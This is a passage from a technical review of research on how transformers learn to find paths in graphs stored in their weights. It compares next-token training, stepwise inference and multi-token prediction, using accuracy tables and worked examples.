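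| degree of the pair | accuracy (%) | standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 63.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 or more | 30.8 | 1.3 |

None of these pairs, including those of degree 0, appeared in training. The model found a valid path for about nine in ten of the pairs at degrees 0 and 1, so it could combine a stored edge with a stored connection to the target, as the theory predicts, rather than only reproducing whole paths. Accuracy drops sharply at degree 2, where no first move has support in both tables.

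Pairs of higher degree also tend to need longer paths, and each extra step adds a chance of error. That probably explains some of the decline, but it's hard to see how it could explain most of it. The decline is 6 points from degree 0 to degree 1, 23 from 1 to 2, and 33 from 2 to 3. Comparing pairs with equally long paths would be a cleaner test.

An accuracy of 64% is also far from zero, partly because a model can succeed without knowing the connection, for instance when most neighbours of the source happen to lead to the target. The evidence for the first position is therefore the fall in accuracy from one degree to the next.

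Overall accuracy in the same experiment was 89.3%. Given the accuracy at each degree, pairs of degree 2 and above must have made up at most about 12% of the test. So even with only a tenth of the pairs in training, most of the test didn't require joining separate segments.

### More layers, heads and dimensions

The proof covers a single layer, so it doesn't show whether larger models do better. Zhong and colleagues varied the number of layers and heads on ten fixed graphs and found that larger models improved accuracy on degree-2 pairs only marginally. This agrees with the earlier results of Wang and colleagues, whose largest models had six layers and six heads.

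Ye and colleagues proved that deeper transformers can combine edges when the model receives the graph as input. Here the edges are stored in the weights, and next-token training apparently didn't lead the extra layers to combine them. The experiments don't rule out that a much deeper model or much longer training would change this.

Wang and colleagues concluded that embedding size has the greatest effect on accuracy, because one-layer models did well when the embedding was large relative to the graph, and six-layer models did badly when it was small. In those experiments, however, they kept the embedding at 120 dimensions and varied the size of the graph, so other properties of the task changed too.

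Feng and colleagues compared embedding sizes on graphs of up to 500 nodes with an edge probability of 0.1. Their procedure discarded any answer that didn't end at the target and tried again, but it didn't check whether the edges in the answer existed. On 300-node graphs, the next-token models returned a path with a non-existent edge 5.4% of the time with 120 embedding dimensions and 2.4% of the time with 384. With 384 dimensions, the procedure returned a valid path for 95.0 to 98.3% of test pairs, depending on the size of the graph, and rarely needed a second attempt.

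A larger embedding clearly helps with the task as a whole. But those figures combine pairs of every degree, and Zhong and colleagues got a different result when they looked at degree-2 pairs alone. Each row of the next table is an average over 100 graphs, with next-token training throughout:

| nodes | embedding dimensions | accuracy at degree 2 (%) | standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 63.0 | 0.9 |
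| 200 | 120 | 60.9 | 0.8 |
| 300 | 120 | 56.2 | 0.6 |
| 300 | 320 | 55.9 | 0.6 |

On the 300-node graphs, increasing the embedding from 120 to 320 dimensions made no measurable difference, though the same increase helped models trained to predict two tokens ahead.

A model with a small embedding may lack the room to store every connection in its training data, and a larger embedding fixes that. If the same shortage caused the errors at degree 2, a larger embedding should have made those errors less common too, but it didn't. This suggests that training never raises the missing entries, in which case extra capacity wouldn't help.

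### Blocksworld

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their account holds outside random graphs, using a standard planning problem called Blocksworld. The planner has to rearrange blocks from one configuration into another by moving one block at a time. Four blocks have 73 possible configurations. Wang and colleagues treat each configuration as a node and each legal move as an edge. The original benchmark requires a list of actions, but their model outputs the sequence of configurations, which makes this a path-finding task.

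Training used 80% of all pairs of configurations and 50,000 generated sequences, and testing used the remaining pairs. One-layer, one-head models with 30, 60 and 120 dimensions all reached nearly 100% accuracy, although the smaller ones took longer.

The test contained no pair of degree 2 or more, so it doesn't test the claim about transitive reachability. The model's high accuracy isn't evidence of whether it can join separate segments.

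Every configuration of the four blocks can reach every other, so all entries of the true reachability table are 1. But Wang and colleagues excluded training paths with cycles, so 24 of the configurations never have an observed entry for any target except themselves. These appear to be the 24 ways of stacking all four blocks in one tower. The only legal move from a tower is to take off the top block, so a path that enters a tower can leave only by returning to the configuration it came from, which creates a cycle. A tower can therefore only be the start or the end of a training path.

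In the trained model, the 24 columns for these configurations had noticeably lower target weights than the others. The model had again stored an incomplete table, even though its accuracy was nearly perfect. The missing entries did not reduce its accuracy because no path without a cycle needs to pass through a tower. So a gap in the stored table causes errors only when a path depends on the missing entry.

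Zhong and colleagues made the same problem harder by providing far fewer training paths. Their training set contains every one-move path, plus an equal number of paths of each length from 2 to 6. On 5,000 test paths with more than one move, the next-token model solved 45.6% when trained with 100 paths per length and 77.9% with 500. Accuracy evidently depends on how much of the graph the training paths cover. Zhong and colleagues do not report accuracy by degree for this test, so the results do not separate pairs that require joining segments from pairs on which the model had too little training.

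### How independent the evidence is

The measurements so far come from closely connected teams. Two researchers worked on both ALPINE and the multi-token paper, and everyone who wrote the 2026 paper on aborting had worked on at least one of those two projects. The 2025 paper on reinforcement learning by Wang and colleagues also builds on the original finding. Feng and colleagues still treat observed reachability as incomplete, and suggest repeated attempts as a workaround. It is worthwhile for the same people to repeat an experiment on new graphs with new code, but a replication by an unrelated group would be stronger support.

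Among the later studies, Roy and Saparov's appears to be the closest independent test, though it isn't a replication. Their models answer whether a path exists and don't have to write one. The results are mixed. On graphs made of ten separate chains, accuracy on held-out pairs was close to 60% with 50 nodes in total and close to 80% with 100 nodes. Larger embeddings didn't help on the 100-node version and increased the test loss. Zhong and colleagues found something similar for degree-2 pairs, although on a different task. With 200 or more nodes in the ten chains, accuracy came close to 100%, which Roy and Saparov attribute to the larger number of connected pairs in training.

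On two-dimensional grids, transformers predicted reachability for held-out pairs with nearly perfect accuracy at every size from 50 to 800 nodes, and larger embeddings reduced the test loss. The training data included a direct "yes" or "no" for almost every other pair of nodes, but the result suggests that learned embeddings can carry information from one entry of the reachability table to another if the graph has a simple enough layout. Random DAGs have no obvious layout of that kind, and a path-finding experiment on grids would help show how much of the failure is due to the choice of graph.

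## The argument that models join known path segments step by step

Khona and colleagues argue that writing out intermediate nodes lets a model go beyond its training paths. To answer immediately whether A reaches C, a model needs to have stored something about that pair. If it writes out the path instead, it can combine a step learned from one training path with the next step learned from another, reaching C by a route that no training example contains. They call this "stitching", and much of their work examines when it helps.

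### Reasoning from local experience

The idea goes back to *Why think step by step?*, in which Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023) asked why a language model often answers better after writing intermediate steps, even though the steps give it no new data. They argued that the steps help because training data is local. An article about France names its capital, and an article about Paris describes its climate, but few articles about France give the climate of the capital. A model can connect the two facts by writing "Paris" first.

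They prove a version of this for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The training samples show only adjacent pairs, and the loss includes a term that moves every prediction towards a uniform guess. For two variables that never occur together, no training data counteracts this term, so the model's direct prediction is the uniform guess. For adjacent variables, the model learns a mixture of the true probability and the uniform guess. Chaining these mixtures gives an estimate closer to the true probability than the direct prediction is.

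Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, B copies A with probability 0.9, and C copies B with probability 0.9. If A is 1, then C is 1 with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Predicting C directly from A gives 0.5. If the model has learned a copying probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9 for each step, going through B gives 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, which is still wrong but much closer to 0.82.

Prystawski and colleagues then trained transformers on samples from ten networks of 100 such variables. Each sample showed only a small neighbourhood of the network, and 25 pairs of strongly related variables per network never appeared together. On those pairs, the models were significantly more accurate when they generated other variables until they reached the target. The advantage disappeared when each sample showed almost the whole network. When the neighbourhoods came from a different network, variables seen together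 had little influence on each other, so the models had no reliable steps to chain.

This explains why a model that writes steps should do better than one that answers directly. It doesn't fully explain path-finding, because a model in these experiments can generate irrelevant variables and still reach the useful ones later, and the number of variables it generated had little relation to its accuracy. A path-finding model can't recover from a wrong step this way. At node 2 of the six-node example, on the way to 5, having learned both edges well isn't enough for the model to choose the right one.

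### Two kinds of graph and two training sets

Khona and colleagues use two kinds of DAG with 200 nodes each. The random kind, which they call Bernoulli, is generated the same way as the graphs of Wang and colleagues, with an edge probability of 0.05, which gives about 1,000 edges. The layered kind, which they call hierarchical, has ten layers of 20 nodes, and edges run only from one layer to the next. Every path between two given nodes therefore has the same length, and the longest paths have nine edges.

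They give the edge probability between neighbouring layers as 0.05 too, but that would produce about 180 edges on average. Connecting 200 nodes takes at least 199, and their procedure discards graphs that aren't connected, so the graphs they used were probably denser. In a further experiment on layered graphs, they vary the probability from 0.08 to 0.12.

From each graph they build two training sets. Each sequence in the stepwise set lists the goal, the full path and a label. The direct set gives only the goal, the start and the label. For a path from 1 to 5 in the six-node graph, the stepwise sequence would be "5 1 2 3 4 5 path" and the direct one "5 1 path". They train a separate two-layer model with 64-dimensional embeddings on each set, using ordinary next-token prediction.

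For the main comparison, Khona and colleagues train the model on the single edges, all the paths between 20% of the connected pairs, and an equal number of unconnected pairs labeled "no path". They then test it on pairs it hasn't seen and check whether it labels each one as connected or unconnected.

This score has two weaknesses. It checks only the final label, which a stepwise model can get right even after writing an invalid path. Many of the "no path" cases may also be easy. In the layered graph, 21,800 of the 39,800 ordered pairs of different nodes run backwards or within a single layer, so a model can reject them once it knows which layer each node is in. Several of the other experiments examine the paths themselves.

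### The stepwise inference gap

Stepwise models classified unseen pairs more accurately than direct models on both kinds of graph. Khona and colleagues call this difference the stepwise inference gap. It was larger on the layered graph, where connected nodes tend to be further apart. The gap remained when they replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the training tokens with random ones. It shrank as they added edges to the layered graph, which they attribute to the model having less need to stitch together subpaths from training. *Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (Khona, Okawa and colleagues, 2023), an earlier workshop version of the work, concludes more narrowly that stepwise navigation helps when the graph is hierarchical and the model has to do this stitching.

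High accuracy on the random graph is not strong evidence of stitching, because the training data includes every path between each training pair, and those paths also show many other reachable pairs. Suppose a node k can reach a target, and ten other nodes can reach k. Each of those ten can then reach the target through k. If any of the ten resulting pairs is in the training set, some training path to the target passes through k, which gives k an observed entry. With 20% of pairs in training, the chance that none of the ten is included is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such nodes, it is about 1%. Most held-out pairs on the random graph therefore probably have degree 0 or 1.

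The layered graph allows a stricter test. Khona and colleagues choose a threshold Δ, train only on pairs fewer than Δ layers apart, and test on pairs at least Δ layers apart. With Δ = 3, the longest training path has two edges, and the test pairs are three to nine layers apart. No training path is long enough to connect any test pair, so every correct path must combine segments from several training paths.

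All test pairs in this design also have degree 2 or higher, and at those degrees stored connections alone don't support a first move. A training path covers at most Δ − 1 layers, and observed reachability excludes the path's source. Nodes with an observed entry are therefore at most Δ − 2 layers from the target, so a start node Δ layers away needs at least two steps to reach one of them.

The gap grew as Δ became smaller. Khona and colleagues suggest that shorter training paths require more stitching, which is easier to do one step at a time than all at once. They also show a generated path that runs through parts of three training paths. This is their best evidence for the second position, but the gap is a difference between two accuracies, so it can widen because direct inference gets worse, even if stepwise inference isn't especially accurate. The label problem applies here too. A breakdown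 of valid paths by distance would have been more informative.

### The mechanism in a one-layer model

To see how a model chooses its steps, Khona and colleagues trained a smaller one on the path-finding task. It has a single attention head and no feed-forward layer. Its attention falls mostly on the goal and the current node, and they found that a short procedure reproduces its behaviour:

1. Multiply the embeddings of the goal and the current node by the model's value matrix, which gives the value vectors v(goal) and v(current).
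2. Add the two vectors.
3. Compute the inner product of the sum with the token embedding e(k) of every node k, and move to the node with the highest result.

The score of node k is therefore

z(k) = e(k) · v(goal) + e(k) · v(current)

which has the same additive form as the sum of target weights and current-node weights in the simplified model of Wang and colleagues.

On 500 held-out pairs, the procedure answered 499 correctly (99.8%) and the full one-layer model 498 (99.6%), which is not a meaningful difference. On 2,000 held-out pairs, the two produced identical paths more than 75% of the time. A different path is not necessarily an error, because a pair of nodes often has many valid paths.

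The score's term for the current node raises the scores of that node's neighbours, and its term for the goal must determine which neighbour is the right one. Khona and colleagues propose that the embeddings contain an approximate measure of distance, so that the model moves to the neighbour closest to the goal. In support, they show that the inner product e(k) · v(goal) falls as the average length of the paths from k to the goal increases, with a fitted slope of −0.106.

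This could solve the problem at node 2, because the model no longer needs a separate entry for every combination of target and node. A small made-up example shows how. Place nodes 1 to 5 of the six-node graph at positions 1 to 5 on a line, and node 6 at position 0. Give a node at position x the token embedding (x, −x²/2), and a goal at position g the value vector (g, 1). The inner product is

gx − x²/2 = g²/2 − (g − x)²/2

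so it is highest for nodes closest to the goal. For goal 5, node 3 scores 10.5 and node 6 scores 0. The model moves to node 3 even if no training path to 5 ever did, because the position of node 3 serves for every goal. Whether training on the seven example sequences would find these positions is a different matter.

The experiments with embedding size are consistent with this account. Khona and colleagues varied the size from 4 to 64 dimensions on a random graph with 200 nodes. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose abruptly at about 20 dimensions, and above that the model solved all of them. A table of 200 goals by 200 nodes has 40,000 entries, and a model with 20-dimensional embeddings can't set each entry independently.

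But the downward slope doesn't show that the model has inferred connections it never observed. The slope is an average over nodes, and Khona and colleagues didn't separate nodes that had occurred on training paths to the goal from nodes that hadn't. Nodes near a goal may also be the ones that training paths to it visit most often, in which case stored frequencies would produce a similar slope. The high accuracy doesn't show this inference either, since held-out pairs in a random graph usually require little joining of path segments.

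### Distance from edges alone

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from a different graph, that training can produce distance-like embeddings. The graph is star-shaped, with many separate arms of equal length. The prompt names the end of one arm, and the model has to write the path to it from the centre. Only the first step requires a choice, since each later node has one way forward. If the model had stored only a table of edges, it would have to work back through the whole arm before writing anything.

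Models were trained on every edge and on the first step for 75% of the arms. On the remaining arms, they predicted the first step with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs with as many as 50,000 nodes. The embedding for the end of an arm was closer to the embedding for the first node on the same arm than to those for the first nodes on other arms. This pattern appeared even in models trained only on single edges, where the two nodes never occurred in the same training example.

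Noroozizadeh and colleagues call this geometric memory, as opposed to associative memory, which works like a lookup table. They can't fully explain why it develops. In small graphs, their models could store the edges in a lookup table within two training steps, while the geometric arrangement took about 100. By their measures, a lookup table would have needed at most about twice as much space, so neither speed nor compactness explains why training moved on to the geometric form.

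Their result supports the mechanism that Khona and colleagues propose, but the task differs. In the large graphs, the training data had to include each edge in both directions, so every node can reach every other and the model only needs to represent which nodes are close together. In a DAG, the embeddings must also represent direction, because a node just beyond the target is close to it but can't lead back to it.

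Noroozizadeh and colleagues also give several reasons the earlier task was easier. Its training paths had different lengths, so the model could learn short ones first. The loss covered every step of the path, and the test paths overlapped with the training paths, which may have let the model stitch together pieces it had seen. The overlap weakens the earlier work as evidence for silent multi-step reasoning, but it doesn't count against Khona and colleagues' claim that their models stitch known pieces together.

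### The preference for shorter paths

Khona and colleagues found that, on the random graph, the paths their model generated were consistently shorter on average than all the real paths between the same pairs of nodes. They call this a simplicity bias and attribute it to the mechanism above, since a model that always moves to the neighbour closest to the goal tends to take short routes.

A simpler possibility is that the model copies its training data, which can be checked by counting path lengths. A graph with edges A→B, A→D, B→C, B→D and C→D has three routes from A to D, with one, two and three edges, so the average length is 2. A training text that contains each route once moves from A to B twice and from A straight to D once. A model that sampled moves at the frequencies in this text would write paths of average length 2. A model that always took the most frequent move would go to B first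 and never use the shortest route.

The same holds in general for this training set, which gives every route between a chosen pair the same weight. Apart from the single edges, which appear as extra examples, the share of moves from node i to node k on the way to target t is

(number of routes from k to t) / (number of routes from i to t)

so the text favours next nodes with many routes to the target. In a random DAG these are usually the ones furthest from it. With an edge probability of 0.05, two nodes whose numbers differ by d have 0.05 × 1.05^(d−1) routes between them on average, which comes to about 6 for d = 100 and 780 for d = 199. The short-path preference therefore departs from the training distribution, and picking the most frequent move at each step would push the model the other way.

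The answer depends on how the training paths were drawn. Wang and colleagues choose uniformly among usable neighbours. In the four-node example, paths drawn this way take the direct edge half the time and average 1.75 in length, so a model trained on them would write somewhat shorter paths simply by copying.

Khona and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the preference, but it partly assumes the result. They split the probability of the next node into a part for whether the edge exists and a part for how likely the goal is from that node. They assume the second part falls exponentially with distance. For the training text they used, the route-counting formula gives a different rule.

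The additive score may be part of the reason the paths get shorter. Every training path ends with a move onto its target, so training strongly favours giving a node a high score when it is the target. In an additive model, that boost is the same at every current node. A node might have a direct edge to the target as well as hundreds of longer routes, and the boost could outweigh all of them. This would shorten paths without any stored measure of distance. Training the same model on texts that favour long or short routes would help to separate the explanations.

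Other studies suggest that transformers don't generally favour short outputs. In *Spectral Journey* (2025), models trained to generate shortest paths failed mostly where many slightly longer paths existed, and gave those longer paths a noticeable probability. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) compares models trained to write efficient or inefficient reasoning before giving a shortest path. The inefficient reasoning was about 75% longer, yet only the model trained on it generalised reliably to new graphs. In both studies, each question has a different graph, so the results may not apply to a graph stored in the weights.

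### Missteps, planning failures and temperature

A path can also be short because the model skipped a node. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (2026) describes how this could happen if a model's predictions mix one-step moves with longer ones. Suppose node v has four neighbours, and each of them leads only to node u. A random walk from v reaches each neighbour with probability 0.25 after one step, and reaches u with certainty after two. If the model gives one-step moves a weight of 0.7 and two-step moves a weight of 0.3, each neighbour gets a probability of 0.175 and u gets 0.3. The most likely next node would then be u, although no edge leads from v to u.

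Khona and colleagues tracked two kinds of error during training, averaging over three runs. A misstep is a move along an edge that doesn't exist, and a planning failure is a path that doesn't end at the requested goal. Missteps declined first, and planning failures began to fall at around the 200th training step. The model thus learned to stay on real edges before it learned to reach the goal.

One would expect this order from the training text. An edge occurs on paths to many different goals, and the model can learn it from all of them, but it can learn which nodes lead to a particular goal only from paths to that goal. Because missteps decline early, skipped nodes are also unlikely to account for most of the short-path preference in a fully trained model.

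Errors return when the model samples more randomly. Khona and colleagues controlled this with the temperature, a number that divides all the model's scores before softmax. If one node has a score of 2 and another has 0, the first gets a probability of 0.98 at temperature 0.5, 0.88 at temperature 1 and 0.66 at temperature 3. At temperature 0 the model always takes the highest-scoring node.

Researchers asked the model for a path between the same two nodes 3,000 times at each of several temperatures from 0 to 3. As the temperature rose, the model produced more distinct paths, but a smaller share of them were valid. It produced the most distinct valid paths at an intermediate temperature. So the model can produce routes other than its most likely one, but sampling more of them also produces more wrong moves.

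The slope of the distance measure suggests why temperature might also matter for path length. If the inner products went into softmax unchanged, being one edge closer to the goal would multiply a node's odds by exp(0.106), an increase of about 11%. This advantage has little effect when the model samples, but it decides the move when the model always takes the highest score, provided that the scores for the current node are about equal.

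### Chains of graphs in the prompt

In a further experiment, Khona and colleagues generated ten random graphs of 100 nodes and joined several of them into a chain by adding an edge from the end of each graph to the start of the next. The model can store the ten graphs in its weights, but the order of the chain changes between prompts, so each prompt includes example paths that cross from one graph to the next and show which graphs are linked. The model then has to write a path through the whole chain.

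The ten graphs form 45 pairs. Training used links between the graphs in 35 of these pairs, and the tests used links between the graphs in the other ten. The edge probability within each graph was 0.95, so most nodes had a direct edge to almost every later one, and finding a path through a single graph was easy. The hard part was following the links in the right order. An answer counted as correct only if it ended at the goal and used every link in the chain.

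The models followed chains in orders that did not appear in training, so they could combine segments from the prompt in new ways. They succeeded with up to four graphs between the first and the last, the most in any training chain, and failed with more. When the prompt contained two different chains between the same start and end, the models were much more likely to follow the one that came first.

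From this, Khona and colleagues conjecture that large language models will also fail on chains of reasoning longer than those in their training data, even when they write out each step. Their experiment with the threshold Δ shows that the limit varies by setting, because stepwise models kept an advantage on paths longer than any they had trained on. In that experiment, the links are stored in the weights, and the model needs only the goal and the current node to choose each move. When the chain is in the prompt, the model also has to find the right link among several examples, and a longer chain gives it more examples to search than it saw in training.

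## The argument that the training objective is at fault

A one-layer transformer can store a complete reachability table, but next-token training never increases the weight for an unobserved connection. If the loss is the problem, the same network should learn more when trained with a different loss.

Researchers have tried two alternatives on the fixed-graph task. Zhong and colleagues keep the training paths but train the model to predict more than one token ahead. Wang and colleagues, in their paper on reinforcement learning, let the model write its own paths and reward the good ones.

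### Predicting two tokens ahead

In two-token prediction, the model predicts the next token and, at the same position, the token after that. The second prediction is used only in training. At test time, the model writes one node at a time from its ordinary next-token scores, so the tested network has the same size and shape as the baseline.

The extra prediction comes from a transfer layer, which turns the scores for the next step into scores for the step after it. In the simplified model, this layer is a single matrix, W^T. With i for the current node, j for the target and z(d) for the ordinary next-step score of node d, the score for finding node k two steps ahead is

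z₂(k) = Σ_d z(d) · W^T(d, k), where z(d) = W^M(i, d) + W^V(j, d)

If W^T equals the adjacency matrix, z₂(k) is the sum of the next-step scores of all nodes that have an edge to k. This sum combines "d is a good next node" with "d leads to k", which is the operation missing from next-token training.

The second-step loss is the cross-entropy loss for predicting the token two places ahead. Training minimises the sum of this loss and the ordinary next-token loss. Two theorems describe how the second-step loss affects the weights.

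Theorem 1 describes how the second-step loss changes the transfer matrix, W^T. If, for some current node and target, node k appears two steps ahead in the training text more often than the model predicts, the loss raises W^T(d, k) for every node d with a positive next-step score. If the model predicts k too often, the loss lowers those weights. When the right nodes have the high next-step scores, the increased weights correspond to real edges into k, and the transfer matrix comes to resemble the adjacency matrix.

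The next-token loss has to produce some useful scores before the transfer matrix can learn anything. If all three matrices start at zero, the second-step loss can't change any of them, because its gradient for each matrix contains a factor from one of the others.

Theorem 2 covers the target weights W^V and the current-node weights W^M. Suppose again that, on a path from i to j, the text has a node k′ two steps ahead more often than the model predicts. The second-step loss then raises both W^V(j, k) and W^M(i, k) for every node k with a positive transfer weight to k′. Node k gets these increases because it leads to k′, even if no training path to j went through k.

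### A second route to node 4

To show the effect, the six-node graph needs two more edges, 7→8 and 8→4. The training data also needs the usual single-edge sequences for them and the path "7 5 7 8 4 5". Node 4 then has incoming edges from 3 and 8. As before, node 3 can reach 5, but no training path to 5 moves to node 3.

This example assumes that the transfer matrix equals the adjacency matrix, all other weights start at zero, and the newline is left out. Three positions in the training text provide a second-step prediction for target 5. In the new path, node 4 comes two steps after 7 and node 5 two steps after 8. In "3 5 3 4 5", node 5 comes two steps after 3.

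With eight possible nodes, the model initially expects each one 3 × 1/8 = 0.375 times over these three predictions. The text contains node 4 once, which is 0.625 more than expected. Nodes 3 and 8 are the ones with an edge to 4, so the second-step loss raises both of their target weights by 0.625. The next table gives the changes to row 5 of W^V after one gradient step of size 1:

| node k | can it reach 5? | change from next-token loss | change from second-step loss | total |
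|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | −0.75 | −0.375 | −1.125 |
| 2 | yes | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.5 |
| 3 | yes | −0.75 | +0.625 | −0.125 |
| 4 | yes | +1.25 | +1.625 | +2.875 |
| 5 | yes | +2.25 | 0 | +2.25 |
| 6 | no | −0.75 | 0 | −0.75 |
| 7 | yes | −0.75 | −0.375 | −1.125 |
| 8 | yes | +0.25 | +0.625 | +0.875 |

Under the next-token loss alone, nodes 3 and 6 fall by the same amount. With the second-step loss added, node 3 ends up 0.625 above node 6. When the model is at node 2 with target 5, the target weights now favour the correct node instead of cancelling.

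The same prediction also gives weight to an edge from 7 to 3 that isn't in the graph. In the text, node 4 comes two steps after node 7, and both 3 and 8 lead to 4, so the loss raises W^M(7, 3) along with W^M(7, 8). After the same step, W^M(7, 3) is 0.625 and W^M(7, 8) is 2.625. The false edge does little harm here because node 8's total score is 3.5 and node 3's is only 0.5. Zhong and colleagues call this effect spurious adjacency and consider it hard to avoid because one error signal trains both matrices.

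Node 2's weight falls further than any other node's, even though node 2 can reach 5. Its neighbours are 3 and 6, and neither appears two steps ahead on any training path to 5. In general, the second-step loss can raise node k's weight for a target only if k has an edge to a node that appears at least two moves into some training path to that target. Without the path through 7 and 8, node 3 would not meet this condition either. On the original seven sequences, the second-step loss would lower node 3's weight and leave node 6's unchanged, making the choice at node 2 slightly worse.

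Predicting n tokens ahead needs one transfer layer for each extra token. The layer for the nth token should approximate the (n−1)th power of the adjacency matrix, which counts routes with n−1 edges. With three-token prediction, a node can therefore gain weight if it is two edges away from a node that appears later on a training path to the target.

### What the weights look like after training

Zhong and colleagues checked the mechanism by training the simplified model on a 100-node graph, with the transfer matrix fixed to the true adjacency matrix, and then averaging the other weights by type. They call an entry "learnable" if the model should be able to learn it from the second-step loss.

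| matrix | type of entry | average weight |
|---|---|---|
| W^V | observed reachability | 0.63 |
| W^V | learnable from the second step | 0.34 |
| W^V | all others | −0.01 |
| W^M | true edges | 1.90 |
| W^M | learnable from the second step | 0.16 |
| W^M | all others | −0.01 |

The learnable reachability entries had about half the weight of the observed ones. The learnable entries in W^M, which include the false edges, had less than a tenth of the weight of real edges. So, at least on average, the benefit of learning unobserved reachability is much larger than the side effect of learning false edges.

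When the model also had to learn the transfer matrix, as it does in normal use, the average target weights were 0.89 for observed connections, 0.31 for true but unobserved ones, and −1.21 for connections that don't exist. ALPINE found almost no difference between the last two groups after next-token training. Some of the gap between 0.31 and −1.21 may come from nodes with a higher number than the target, which are easy cases that ALPINE left out and make up nearly half of the table.

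The learned transfer matrix also contained entries that aren't edges. Training paths often differ only by an extra node in the middle, as in "a b d" and "a b c d", so the model gives fairly high next-step scores to nodes that are two steps away. The transfer matrix then learns some longer jumps as if they were single edges. These jumps are noise in the adjacency matrix, but they can also carry reachability further back than one edge. Zhong and colleagues suggest this is why two-token models improve on pairs of degree 3, where exact one-edge transfers would help less.

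### Giving the transfer layer the true next token

The transfer layer starts from the model's prediction of the next node, so if that prediction is poor, the layer learns the wrong edges. In the example, the model at node 7 may still give high scores to nodes 4 and 5 because the target is 5. In that case, training strengthens transfers from 4 to 4 and from 5 to 4, although neither edge exists.

Next-token injection corrects the guess during training by adding the embedding of the true next token, multiplied by a learned number, to the vector that enters the transfer layer. At node 7, the layer receives the embedding of node 8 along with the model's guess and has to predict node 4, which trains the model directly on the step from 8 to 4. Nothing changes at test time, because the transfer layer is used only in training.

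In an ordinary transformer trained on a 100-node graph, injection made the transfer layer separate real edges from the rest much more clearly. The average entry for real edges rose from 0.82 without injection to 4.01 with it, while the average for the rest went from −0.01 to −0.05.

A possible drawback is that, if the learned number became very large, the transfer layer could predict the second token from the injected one without using the model's own scores. The second-step loss would then barely train the rest of the network. The accuracy results suggest that this doesn't happen in training.

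Zhong and colleagues also replaced the linear transfer layer with a small transformer of one, three or six layers. The small transformer adds computation during training but, like the linear layer, is not used when the model generates a path.

### Accuracy against the next-token baseline

The next table compares the methods on the same 100-node graphs as the next-token baseline. Meta and DeepSeek, two companies that develop large language models, each have their own design for multi-token prediction. Meta's design, the simplest one compared here, gives each future token a separate output layer. "Injection" means next-token injection. All figures are percentages.

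| training | degree 0 | degree 1 | degree 2 | degree 3+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next-token | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| 2-token, Meta's design | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| 2-token, DeepSeek's design | 93.7 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 |
| 2-token, injection, linear transfer | 94.1 | 90.0 | 69.5 | 39.3 |
| 2-token, injection, 6-layer transfer | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |
| 3-token, Meta's design | 90.8 | 83.4 | 62.2 | 34.6 |
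| 3-token, injection, linear transfer | 92.2 | 87.4 | 63.4 | 43.0 |
| 3-token, injection, 3-layer transfer | 93.3 | 89.5 | 72.0 | 45.4 |
| 3-token, injection, 6-layer transfer | 93.6 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 45.2 |

The best result at degree 2 is 72.8%, 9 points above the baseline. At degree 3 and above, the best is 45.4%, a gain of almost 15 points. The standard errors are roughly 0.5 points at degree 2 and 1.2 at degree 3, so these gains are too large to be due to chance.

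It is less clear how much of the gain comes from learning new connections. The enhanced models also do better at degrees 0 and 1, where the stored tables were already sufficient. With two-token prediction, injection and a six-layer transfer layer, the error rate falls by about a quarter at degrees 0, 1 and 2, and by about a fifth at degree 3. A model that simply made fewer mistakes of every kind would show much the same pattern.

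The plain two-token model is better evidence, although its gains are smaller. It does slightly worse than the baseline at degrees 0 and 1, but gains 2.6 points at degree 2 and 5.3 points at degree 3, with each gain about three standard errors. A general improvement would not make the model worse at low degrees, so the results look more like the trade-off in the example, where the second-step loss adds true connections along with some false edges.

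Predicting further ahead doesn't reliably help. Meta's three-token design reaches 62.2% at degree 2, 1.6 points below the baseline, though the difference is a little under two standard errors. It is also worse at degrees 0 and 1, and better only at degree 3. Adding injection with a linear transfer layer brings the degree 2 result back to about the baseline. The clear gains from three-token prediction at degree 2 all come from models whose transfer layer is a transformer.

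The benefit also depends on the size of the embedding. In a separate comparison at degree 2, Zhong and colleagues varied the number of nodes and the number of embedding dimensions:

| training | 100 nodes, 120 dim. | 200 nodes, 120 dim. | 300 nodes, 120 dim. | 300 nodes, 320 dim. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| next-token | 63.0 | 60.9 | 56.2 | 55.9 |
| 2-token | 66.0 | 62.4 | 50.1 | 57.5 |
| 2-token, injection | 69.7 | 63.8 | 53.8 | 65.3 |
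| 2-token, injection, 1-layer transfer | 71.6 | 65.1 | 49.8 | 65.1 |

On 300-node graphs with 120 dimensions, every two-token model did worse than the baseline. With 320 dimensions, the model with injection beat the baseline by more than 9 points. Zhong and colleagues think that the training signals for different tokens conflict when the embedding is too small for the number of nodes. Next-token training gained nothing from the extra dimensions, whereas two-token training provides a signal for the missing connections, which the model needs enough dimensions to store.

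The Blocksworld results are mixed. With 500 training paths of each length, accuracy rose from 77.9% for next-token training to 85.7% for two-token prediction with injection and a six-layer transfer layer. With 100 paths of each length, it rose from 45.6% to 52.8%. But Meta's two-token design scored below the next-token baseline at all five training sizes, and injection with a linear transfer layer did no better than the baseline at three of them. These results show that a richer training objective can help a model make better use of scarce paths, but they don't show that the model does this by joining paths together.

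### A related result with the graph in the prompt

In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that the objective can also change how a model searches. Like Noroozizadeh and colleagues, they use star-shaped graphs, but each prompt lists the edges of its own graph, so the model has to learn a procedure that works on any such graph instead of storing a reachability table.

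With two paths of five nodes each, next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy, the same as guessing the first step, regardless of the amount of training data. Two-token models reached 100% with half a million examples. On star graphs with five paths, a larger next-token model got 97% on its training examples and 20% on new ones, while a three-token model got 100% on both.

The model fails because it can predict most tokens correctly during training without learning to find the target. It sees the correct path so far, so after the first step it can follow the only edge out of the current node.

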